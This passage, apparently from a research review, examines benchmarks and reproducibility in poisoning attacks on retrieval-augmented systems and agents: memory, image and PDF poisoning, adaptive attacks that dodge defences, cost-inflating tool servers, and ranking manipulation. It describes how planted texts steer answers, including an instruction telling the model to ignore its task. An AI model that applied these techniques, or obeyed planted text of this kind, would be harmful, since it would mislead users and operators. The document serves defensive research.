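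*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) introduces MPBench, which measures writing to memory separately from later retrieval. *MemSecBench* (2026) also tests whether testers can selectively repair the memory afterwards. The tasks in MemoryDojo are office work, travel, banking and workplace chat, so they do not show whether a research agent would remember a false claim from a web page and use it in a later report.

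### Images, PDFs and other languages

The image test in RAG Security Bench relies on false text, but *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) altered only the image, leaving captions and other text unchanged. Its end-to-end attack success rate was 40% to 65% across two multimodal RAG designs, in collections of 30,000 entries. This is good evidence that image poisoning can work, though it comes from one attack, not a benchmark of many.

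The benchmarks cover PDFs less thoroughly. Guo and Wei extract only a PDF's text layer, so their pipeline would miss text that appears only in a scan or chart. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) examines the file before software discards its structure, and compares injected PDFs with harmless copies of the same documents. The comparison helps show whether a detector recognises the injection or just a side effect of generating the file. However, the benchmark tests detectors rather than a retrieval system's answers.

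The benchmarks also largely omit languages other than English. SafeRAG is in Chinese, and *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of memory poisoning, includes 200 documents in 20 languages, half of which have relatively few digital resources. With ten documents per language, the margin of error at a success rate of 50% is about ±31 percentage points, so the set can detect a general failure outside English but can't rank the languages. None of the benchmarks in the table appears to test whether a page planted in one language affects an answer in another.

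### Extra cost and personal recommendations

Agent-Fence is the only one of the 34 studies to cover attacks that run up the operator's bill. Newer attack studies measure these costs more directly. *LoopTrap* (2026) measures how many more steps and tokens an agent uses when planted text keeps it from finishing. It tests eight agents, and each average covers ten runs.

*Persistent Billable State* (2026) studies a malicious or compromised tool server, which is close to a C6 attacker. The server returns content that stays in the agent's context, so the operator pays to process it again in later calls. The main measure is the ratio of all input tokens in a session to those in the first call. If the first call uses 2,000 tokens and each of the next four uses 10,000, the ratio is 42,000 / 2,000 = 21. Five clean calls of 2,000 tokens would give a ratio of 5, so testers need to compare the attacked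 session with a clean one.

Personalised recommendation still has no shared attack benchmark. *VirusCascade* (2026) studies how manipulation can spread when recommender agents reflect on their decisions together, whereas earlier work mostly tampered with one agent's memory. In *The Like Trap* (2026), the attacker poisons agents in several stages through a simulated recommender that selects content by similarity. Wang and colleagues list trustworthiness in agentic recommendation as an open problem.

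### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to get past it. Xu and colleagues found that few defences had been tested against such attackers, and they name RobustRAG and RAGShield as exceptions. More typically, *DenialRAG* (2026) tests an attack against five defences without assuming that the attacker knows which one is in use.

Even a simple adaptive test can be informative. The attacker in *TriShieldRAG* (2026) gets past part of a layered defence by leaving out a string that the defence checks for. Anyone who had read the defence's specification could do the same, without computing power or access to the model.

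An adaptive attack may fail because it is weak, not because the defence is strong. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested three adaptive attacks on 72 items. None did better than the ordinary attack even with the defences switched off, and one could produce poisoned text for only 32 of the items. These tests are therefore little evidence of how the defence would cope with a strong adaptive attack.

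In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) show that an overall ASR can also hide new failures. They compare the same queries with and without poisoning, and with and without the defence. Some defences prevented attacks on certain queries but led the system to give the attacker's answer on others where it had not done so before. For example, if an attack succeeds on 40 of 100 queries, and a defence stops 30 of those successes but causes five new ones, the ASR falls from 40% to 15% without showing the five new failures.

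Defences also tend to act late in the pipeline. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 of 64 attack papers describe attacks that start by poisoning stored content, but only four of 56 defence papers focus on protecting that content or tracing failures back to it.

### Too hard or too harmful to test

Some tests are technically possible but would put real users at risk. Editing a popular medical thread to test a commercial research agent would also mislead the people who read the thread, and fake accounts on a real shop could affect genuine sellers. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) includes no tests on deployed agents or real websites, and trains its adaptive attacker on synthetic pages instead.

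Guerra and colleagues show that limited live tests are possible on obscure topics, but their method does not extend to pages that many people read. For widely read pages, Luo and colleagues propose testing on controlled copies of the search environment, built with the vendors' cooperation. Access to the product is then the obstacle, since a vendor could run the test without publishing anything.

Other gaps exist mainly because the tests take a lot of work to build. Adaptive tests need a new attack for each defence, multilingual tests need enough cases and competent human labellers in each language, and memory tests need long sequences of tasks. Realistic tests of corroboration need plausible publishers and page histories. Researchers can build and run all of these tests in a closed environment, without exposing the public to the attacks.

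Neither reason fully explains the lack of C6 tests for search agents. The software behind SafeSearch and WARP already alters what the search tool returns, which is much of what a compromised search service could do. Testers could use the same software to alter every search in a session, or to study cloaking by giving the agent one version of a page and a human checker another.

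## Why results are hard to reproduce

Reproducing a red-team result can mean three things. A team can repeat its own run to check whether it gets the same number. Another team can run the published code, or rebuild the attack from its description, and compare its result with the published one. Researchers can also look for the same effect in a different system, with another retriever, model or collection.

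Published figures for the same attack can vary widely. Black-box PoisonedRAG had an ASR of 97% on NQ in the original paper and 62% when Zhang and colleagues rebuilt it. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) got 88% on GPT-4o with a simple pipeline and 13% after adding two common processing steps. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because each describes a different system.

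### Running the HotFlip attack again

The most direct reproduction is of an attack by Zhong and colleagues, who used HotFlip, a token-swapping method, to write passages that a dense retriever returns for many questions. In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) ran the original code on the same two datasets and five retrievers. They used five random seeds for attacks with one or ten passages, but only one for 50 passages because of computing time. The table shows the share of test questions for which a planted passage reached the top 20, first as published and then as rerun.

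| Retriever | NQ, 1 passage | NQ, 50 passages | MS MARCO, 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% / 80.1% | 99.4% / 99.2% | 98.6% / 97.7% |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5% / 48.4% | 80.9% / 96.0% | 34.9% / 95.3% |
| DPR-nq | 0.0% / 0.0% | 18.8% / 7.0% | 13.9% / 4.7% |
| DPR-mul | 0.0% / 0.0% | 28.3% / 24.4% | 16.3% / 25.6% |
| ANCE | 1.0% / 1.0% | 34.3% / 34.5% | 11.6% / 11.6% |

Li and colleagues call the findings reproducible, which is fair for most rows but not for Contriever-ms, a version of Contriever with further training on MS MARCO. They suspect that the published 0.5% is a typo and got no reply when they wrote to the original authors. But a single typo can't explain this row, because the rerun figures were higher than the published ones in all six comparisons for this retriever, including the ten-passage results. A different model file or setting seems more likely. The discrepancy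 also changes a conclusion, since the further training seems to protect the retriever against 50 passages in the published MS MARCO results but hardly helps in the rerun.

Some of the other differences may be due to chance. The single-run MS MARCO figures are all multiples of 1/43, so they probably come from 43 test questions rather than the 6,980 that Li and colleagues list for the dataset. In that case, DPR-nq's drop from 13.9% to 4.7% is a drop from six questions to two. The gap for Contriever-ms, 15 questions against 41, is far too large to be due to chance.

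The time needed for the original attack also makes it hard to check. One passage took about four hours on one graphics processor, so 50 passages for all ten combinations of retriever and dataset would take about 2,000 hours for each seed. Li and colleagues cut the four hours to 15 minutes, partly by comparing each candidate passage with the average vector of a batch of questions instead of with every question:

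(1/n) × Σ E_q(q_i) · E_p(a) = (average of E_q(q_i)) · E_p(a)

The two sides of the equation are equal for a dot product, so the shortcut should not change the attack's objective. Yet in attacks on Contriever with one passage on NQ, the faster version's success rate had a standard deviation of 19.9 percentage points across seeds, compared with 2.7 for the original code. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to using a single averaged gradient. But the equation implies that this gradient points in the same direction as the sum it replaces, so another difference between the implementations may be responsible.

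Changing only the seed would typically shift the result of a single-passage run of the faster code by about 20 points. With ten passages, the standard deviation falls to 0.4 points. A single seed can therefore be enough for one experiment but nearly useless for another in the same paper, and researchers can only tell which by repeating the runs.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the effect held under less favourable conditions. Passages written for one retriever worked poorly on others. When attackers didn't know users' questions, their success depended on how many passages they planted, though changing as little as 0.01% of a collection sometimes made the search results worse. The attack also tended to work less well on newer retrievers.

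### Attacks that work only for their authors

In RAG Security Bench, BadRAG and Phantom fell well short of their published results, and the benchmark's figures show that they failed at retrieval. BadRAG's attack success rate (ASR) was 35% on NQ, 30% on HotpotQA, 6% on MS MARCO and 0% on the other two datasets, falling roughly in line with the share of planted texts that the retriever found. For Phantom, the retriever found no planted texts on NQ, HotpotQA or BoolQ, so its ASR of 0% on those datasets does not show whether a language model would obey its text.

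When a reimplemented attack fails in a new setting, the attack may be fragile or the reimplementation may be faulty. Running the reimplementation on the original paper's retriever, data and prompt first would help distinguish the two. If it matches the published number there, the later failure comes from the new setting.

Nimase and colleagues had similar trouble with STS, whose released code worked on only one of GEO-BENCH's five datasets. Two of the five came from the STS developers, so the code failed on at least one of their own datasets. GEO-BENCH does not explain why.

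Researchers can also change a method on purpose when they reimplement it. For the Authoritative rewriting style, Nimase and colleagues paraphrased the original prompt and left out its request for claims that sound like guarantees. They warn that their version may be milder. Without that warning, a reader would attribute any difference in strength to the style rather than to the changed prompt.

### The same texts under another script

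The same attack text can receive different scores under different scoring rules. The released StealthRank code produced a set of texts and scored them. Nimase and colleagues rescored those texts under GEO-BENCH's rules, with the same ranking model. The table shows the normalized rank gain, where 1 means moving from last place to first.

| Dataset | StealthRank's own script | GEO-BENCH's script | Change |
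|---|---|---|---|
| STSData | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.40 |
| Ragroll | 0.43 | 0.16 | −0.27 |
| LLM Rank Optimizer | 0.26 | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| C-SEO Bench | 0.08 | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| RewriteToRank | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.20 |

The gain fell from almost four places to about a quarter of a place on STSData, whose lists have ten items, but hardly changed on RewriteToRank. Old results therefore can't be corrected by dividing them all by the same number.

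The StealthRank and GEO-BENCH scripts differ in at least four ways. They use different formats for the product list and different wording for the query. StealthRank's script wraps the input in the chat template of Llama 2, the markers that separate instructions, user text and replies, although the model is Llama 3.1. GEO-BENCH's script uses the model's own template and takes the median rank over ten product orders.

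Nimase and colleagues did not test these differences one at a time, so the cause of the drop is unknown. Finding it would take fairly little work. Four differences with two settings each give 16 combinations, and the texts already exist, so testing them all would only require ranking the lists again.

Rerunning StealthRank's search with the correct template did not restore the attack. Under GEO-BENCH's rules, the new texts had a mean gain of 0.031, compared with 0.051 for the texts from the earlier search. Each version used only one seed, so the small decrease may be noise.

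Even reordering the products can make a successful attack fail. When TAP's search had moved a product to first place in the two orders it used for feedback, the product ranked first in only 78% of cases under the ten new orders, with the same text, model and prompt.

### When a test skips the retriever

Studies of ranking manipulation often give the edited product description directly to the final model. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven such attacks in a fuller pipeline, where a retriever picks ten products from an Amazon search dataset, a reranker keeps five, and a generator recommends three. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, is both the reranker and the generator.

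They ran each attack on 800 targets, with 200 queries for each combination of two retrievers and two starting positions. The results below are for products that start in tenth place, just inside the reranker's input but outside the generator's. The edited product always stays among the ten candidates in the frozen runs, while in the full runs the retriever searches again after the edit. The figures are averages over the sparse and dense retrievers.

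| Attack | Still retrieved after the edit | Recommended, frozen | Recommended, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 59% | 44% | 15% |
| CORE, invented review | 92% | 55% | 47% |
| CORE, argument | 95% | 50% | 54% |
| TAP | 88% | 57% | 40% |
| StealthRank | 77% | 2% | 1% |
| RAF | 77% | 2% | 2% |
| STS | 71% | 1% | 1% |

The fixed instruction, which tells the model to follow the attacker and ignore its task, has the largest drop in performance in the full test. It works on the reranker but makes the product description less relevant to the query, so the retriever often drops the product. CORE's arguments perform slightly better in the full test because they tend to repeat the query, which makes the retriever rank the product higher.

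Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier tests substantially overstated how well these attacks work, and that gradient-based ones such as StealthRank mostly fail before they reach the generator. The table supports the first claim for the fixed instruction and TAP, but much less for CORE. It doesn't support the second, because the gradient-based attacks succeed in at most 2.5% of cases even with retrieval frozen. The missing stages could lower that rate only slightly, so they can't explain the gap between these results and the ones the attacks' inventors published.

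Adding a stage to the pipeline can make an attack stronger. When Yin and colleagues added a reranker that only reordered the ten candidates, the average success rate across the seven attacks rose by 16.5 points. Cutting the list to five then lowered it by 4.6 points. The reranker also favoured attacked products near the end of its input, while the generator favoured those near the beginning. Because the order of the candidates can raise or lower a result, the result is harder to reproduce when a paper doesn't state that order.

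Yin and colleagues tested one model family, and repeating the experiment on another is awkward because they choose each target by where the model ranked it before the attack. A new model ranks the products differently, so it gets different targets, and the two models' results don't cover the same cases.

### Chunks and rerankers

Nie and colleagues ran a similar test for corpus poisoning. They compared a pipeline that has only a retriever and a generator with one that also splits documents into chunks and reranks them. They tested three published attacks and their own, CRCP, on three datasets and six language models. The table gives the ASRs for GPT-4o on NQ.

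| Attack | Retriever only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 88% | 13% |
| The RAG Paradox | 90% | 15% |
| Joint-GCG | 94% | 32% |
| CRCP | 93% | 92% |

Across all datasets and models, the three older attacks fell from 84–96% to 12–37%. Nie and colleagues blame a mismatch of scale, since the attacker tunes a whole document but the system compares the question with pieces of it. They measure this with a signal retention rate:

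SRR = similarity of the best chunk to the question / similarity of the whole document to the question

With chunks of 128 characters, the median for PoisonedRAG was 0.32. They estimate that a chunk needs about 0.70 to survive reranking.

The low figure is hard to reconcile with how black-box PoisonedRAG works. The attack puts the question at the start of the planted text, and NQ questions average about nine words. The first 128 characters should therefore contain the whole question and little else, so that chunk should be very similar to the question. Either the copy of the attack differs from the original or the chunking does something the description omits.

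The comparison also adds chunking and reranking together, so it can't show how much each one contributes. Its results table omits the chunk size, retriever and reranker used to produce the figures. Nie and colleagues designed CRCP for exactly these two steps, so testing on the stronger pipeline favours their attack. The direction of the effect is plausible, but a fall from 88% to 13% needs independent confirmation.

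### One attack in 432 configurations

Comparing two pipelines shows that the setup matters, but not which part of it. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, tried every combination of seven choices:

- two datasets, HotpotQA and MS MARCO
- three retrievers: BM25, a dense retriever, and one that follows links between documents in a graph
- two, three or five retrieved passages
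- one poisoned database, one poisoned and one clean, or two poisoned
- two chunk sizes
- two amounts of overlap between chunks
- two language models, Llama 4 Scout and gpt-oss-120b

Combining the options for seven settings gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 432 configurations. The attack was always a model-written passage that opens with the question and a false answer. The test used 100 pairs of questions, each matching a HotpotQA question with a similar one from MS MARCO.

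A regression then estimated how much each choice changed the ASR on average. Using gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout raised it by 17 points. Compared with BM25, the dense retriever lowered it by 7 points and the graph retriever by 14. Having a second database lowered it by 4 points, while poisoning that database raised it by 6. If these effects are additive, two teams could report ASRs 31 points apart for the same attack just because one used BM25 with gpt-oss-120b and the other used the graph retriever with Llama.

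The effects of these choices also depend on each other. The strongest interaction was between dataset and retriever, with an average coefficient of 0.155, about as large as the biggest effect of any single choice. A retriever that looks safer on MS MARCO may give little protection on HotpotQA. This limits what a team can learn by changing one component on one dataset, which is how most tests in this field work.

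Chunk size and overlap made almost no difference. This doesn't contradict Nie and colleagues, because the chunks here were 512 or 768 tokens, many times longer than 128 characters, so a short planted passage would usually stay in one piece. The study had no reranker. It also used only one attack, so the ranking of the choices may not hold for other attacks. For example, the graph retriever made the models abstain more often, which would help an attacker who wants them to refuse.

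### Small collections and unscaled scores

*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) also studies how results depend on the collection. It compares poisoning attacks across corpora and tests a defence called hybrid retrieval, which combines a vector score with a keyword score such as BM25. The comparison began with nine attacks on each collection, made up of three trials of each of three scenarios. Even if the nine attacks were independent, the margin of error at a rate of 50% would be 33 percentage points, and repeated trials of one scenario are hardly independent. A follow-up was still small, with 25 attacks on a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia documents. A planted text also competes with far fewer documents in that sample than in NQ, which has millions.

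*Semantic Chameleon* also describes a detail that could easily mislead someone who rebuilds the defence. A hybrid retriever typically computes

score = α × vector score + (1 − α) × keyword score

The vector score is a cosine and can't exceed 1, but BM25 has no upper limit. Suppose a passage has a vector score of 0.9 and a BM25 score of 20, and α, the weight on the vector score, is 0.7. The vector part contributes 0.63 and the keyword part contributes 6, so the retriever is nearly a keyword search. An attack that tunes the vector will then fail regardless of the merits of the hybrid design. *Semantic Chameleon* avoids this by rescaling both scores to a range from 0 to 1 for each query. If a paper reports α but not the scaling, readers can't reproduce its retriever.

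### One name for several measures

Two papers can also disagree only because they use the same name for different measures. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025), which proposes defences at the retrieval stage, counts an attack as successful if the retriever returns at least one poisoned document. Li and colleagues do the same for HotFlip. In most RAG studies, "attack success rate" means how often the attack produces a wrong final answer, which is much harder to achieve.

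*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) reports that, in one of its tests, a dense retriever returned the target text in 100% of cases on both datasets. It also states that its findings concern retrieval and do not estimate the success of attacks on answers. A reader who sees the 100% in someone else's comparison table might not see that limitation.

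Scoring rules for answers have similar gaps. In the simple pipeline of Nie and colleagues, GPT-4o gave a correct answer to 33% of NQ questions under PoisonedRAG and the attacker's answer to 88%. These rates add up to 121%, so if they cover the same questions, at least a fifth of the responses counted toward both. This can happen because they count a response as correct whenever it contains the right answer. A response that mentions both answers might mean that the attack succeeded, or the model might be explaining that its sources disagree.

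A benchmark that scores rankings needs a rule for broken output. GEO-BENCH assigns a rank one below last place to any product that the ranker leaves out of its reply. This happens in 3.6% of the unedited lists with Llama 3.1 8B, and in up to 9.5% for some methods with Mistral 7B. Another team might drop these cases and get different averages from the same replies.

### Tests that change by themselves

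Researchers could control the sources of variation described so far with enough effort, but tests on live services change even if nobody touches the code. In SafeSearch, the real pages come from a search on the day of the test, so two teams that run it a month apart use the same test cases, but the planted page competes with different real pages. A lower ASR in the second run could be due to a safer agent or better search results.

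Hosted models also cause this problem, because companies retire them, as Google did with PaLM 2, and a model name may come to refer to a newer version. If the same company's model also judges the answers, an update can change the scores of systems that have not changed. Open models avoid this, and an open model is the main ranker in GEO-BENCH and the only model in Yin and colleagues' pipeline. But open models are often smaller and older than the systems people use, so a team that chooses one for stability may get precise results about a model that few people still run.

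Commercial vendors also keep their products' prompts private. GEO-BENCH suggests how much this can matter, since prompt wording and format are among the things that changed between StealthRank's two scores. An outside tester can record the date, the query and the answer, but can't tell whether a different result next month comes from a new prompt, a new model or new pages.

Researchers also withhold some attack code for safety. This makes misuse harder, but other teams then have to build their own copies, with the same uncertainty that surrounds BadRAG and Phantom. As a compromise, researchers can release the planted texts without the program that wrote them, which lets others check a score but not find out how well the attack works against a new target. Nimase and colleagues release their code, prompts and texts under use restrictions and leave out instructions for attacking live services.

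### What a release needs to contain

A link to a code repository does not by itself make a result reproducible, as the STS code shows. A release is more useful when readers can check more of the experiment without rerunning all of it. Few readers will repeat GEO-BENCH, which took about 2,000 GPU hours and 160,000 calls to GPT-4o-mini.

The paper describes a release that would make its results easier to reproduce. Every run writes a record for each target, with the original text, the edited text, the rank under each product order and the settings that produced the edit. One script rebuilds all the tables from these records, so someone who disagrees with giving each dataset equal weight can change the weights and see the effect within minutes. The records don't solve every problem. Each white-box search used only one seed, and GPT-4o-mini will eventually become unavailable, though its recorded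 answers can still be checked.

The HotFlip reproduction links to its code and lists its five seeds, main software version and hardware. Yin and colleagues link to their code and data. An equivalent release for a search agent would also include the text of every page the agent read, its queries and the order of the results, because the pages may no longer exist when someone tries to check them.

Records for each question can also help explain confusing results in a summary table. In RAG Security Bench, AgentPoison succeeded in 99% or 100% of cases on four datasets. On BoolQ, the retriever again returned only planted texts, yet the table gives an ASR of 0% and an accuracy of 100%. Perhaps the attack failed because BoolQ's questions are yes-or-no, or perhaps the two numbers were swapped. Five or ten of the model's answers would be enough to show which explanation is right.

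### Remedies and their price

*Frozen web snapshots* give every agent the same pages. SearchGEO saves the results of the first search, and HAE-GEO and MosaicLeaks use closed collections. But an agent may write an unforeseen query, which a local search engine then has to answer from the snapshot. That engine will not rank pages as a commercial one does. Snapshots also age. SafeSearch uses cases set after the models' training cutoff, but a later model may have learned about the same events in training. It would then resist a false page by remembering the facts rather than by judging the source. Copyright may also prevent a team from sharing the pages.

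The best compromise is probably to run both a frozen test and a smaller live one. The frozen test shows whether an agent has changed. The live test, with its date and saved results, shows whether the frozen test still resembles the web.

Swappable rankers let researchers run the same edited texts through several models with the same prompt. GEO-BENCH used this approach to show that the order of its methods is fairly stable across models, while the size of the gains varies. However, no shop uses the standard prompt, and the models rank a short list without a retrieval step. Real shops also have ratings, reviews and sales figures, which Yin and colleagues mention as signals that are hard for an attacker to forge. To keep the cases comparable, the test should fix its targets in advance instead of choosing them from each model's own ranking.

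A common injection interface would give researchers a standard way to add a text to a system, record whether the model received it, and remove it. Toolkits such as RAMPART and *raginject* already have versions of this for their own tests. With a shared interface, researchers could run a new attack on many systems without writing new code for each.

It is difficult to decide where the text should enter the system. A page that enters as raw HTML has to survive text extraction, chunking, retrieval and reranking. A passage inserted directly into the prompt skips these steps, and SafeRAG found that texts had a stronger effect the later they entered. An interface with only one entry point would be easy to adopt but would hide the effects of some defences. It would be better to allow several entry points and require researchers to report which one they used for each result.

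### A minimum report

None of these remedies helps much if a paper leaves out basic facts about its test. Most of the following takes a few lines or one extra file:

- *Versions and dates*: the exact retriever, reranker, generator and judge, with the dates of any calls to hosted models or live search.
- *Full prompts*: every prompt, including the chat template and the format of the list or documents.
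- *Retrieval settings*: the number of passages, the chunk size and overlap, the order of the candidates, and the scaling of any combined scores.
- *The attacker's position*: whether the attacker knows the question, the weights or the prompt, how many trial queries they get, and how many texts they plant.
- *The entry point*: where the planted text enters, and which stages it therefore skips.
- *The cases*: how many there are, how the researchers chose them, and how many a filter removed.
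- *Results by stage*: how often the system retrieved the text, how often it reached the generator and how often the attack succeeded, alongside a clean run.
- *The scoring rule*: what counts as success, and what happens to refusals, mixed answers and broken output.
- *Variation*: the number of seeds and the spread between them, with margins of error that allow for related cases.
- *The judge's errors*: false positives and false negatives on a sample that people have labelled, for each system.
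- *Records*: the planted texts, retrieved passages, answers and verdicts for each case, or the reason for withholding them.
- *A check on copied attacks*: the result of each rebuilt attack in its original setting, beside the published number.

The last item is the most likely to take a lot of computing time, especially for an attack like HotFlip. If a full check would take too much, testing the copy on one retriever and one dataset would still show if it doesn't work at all.
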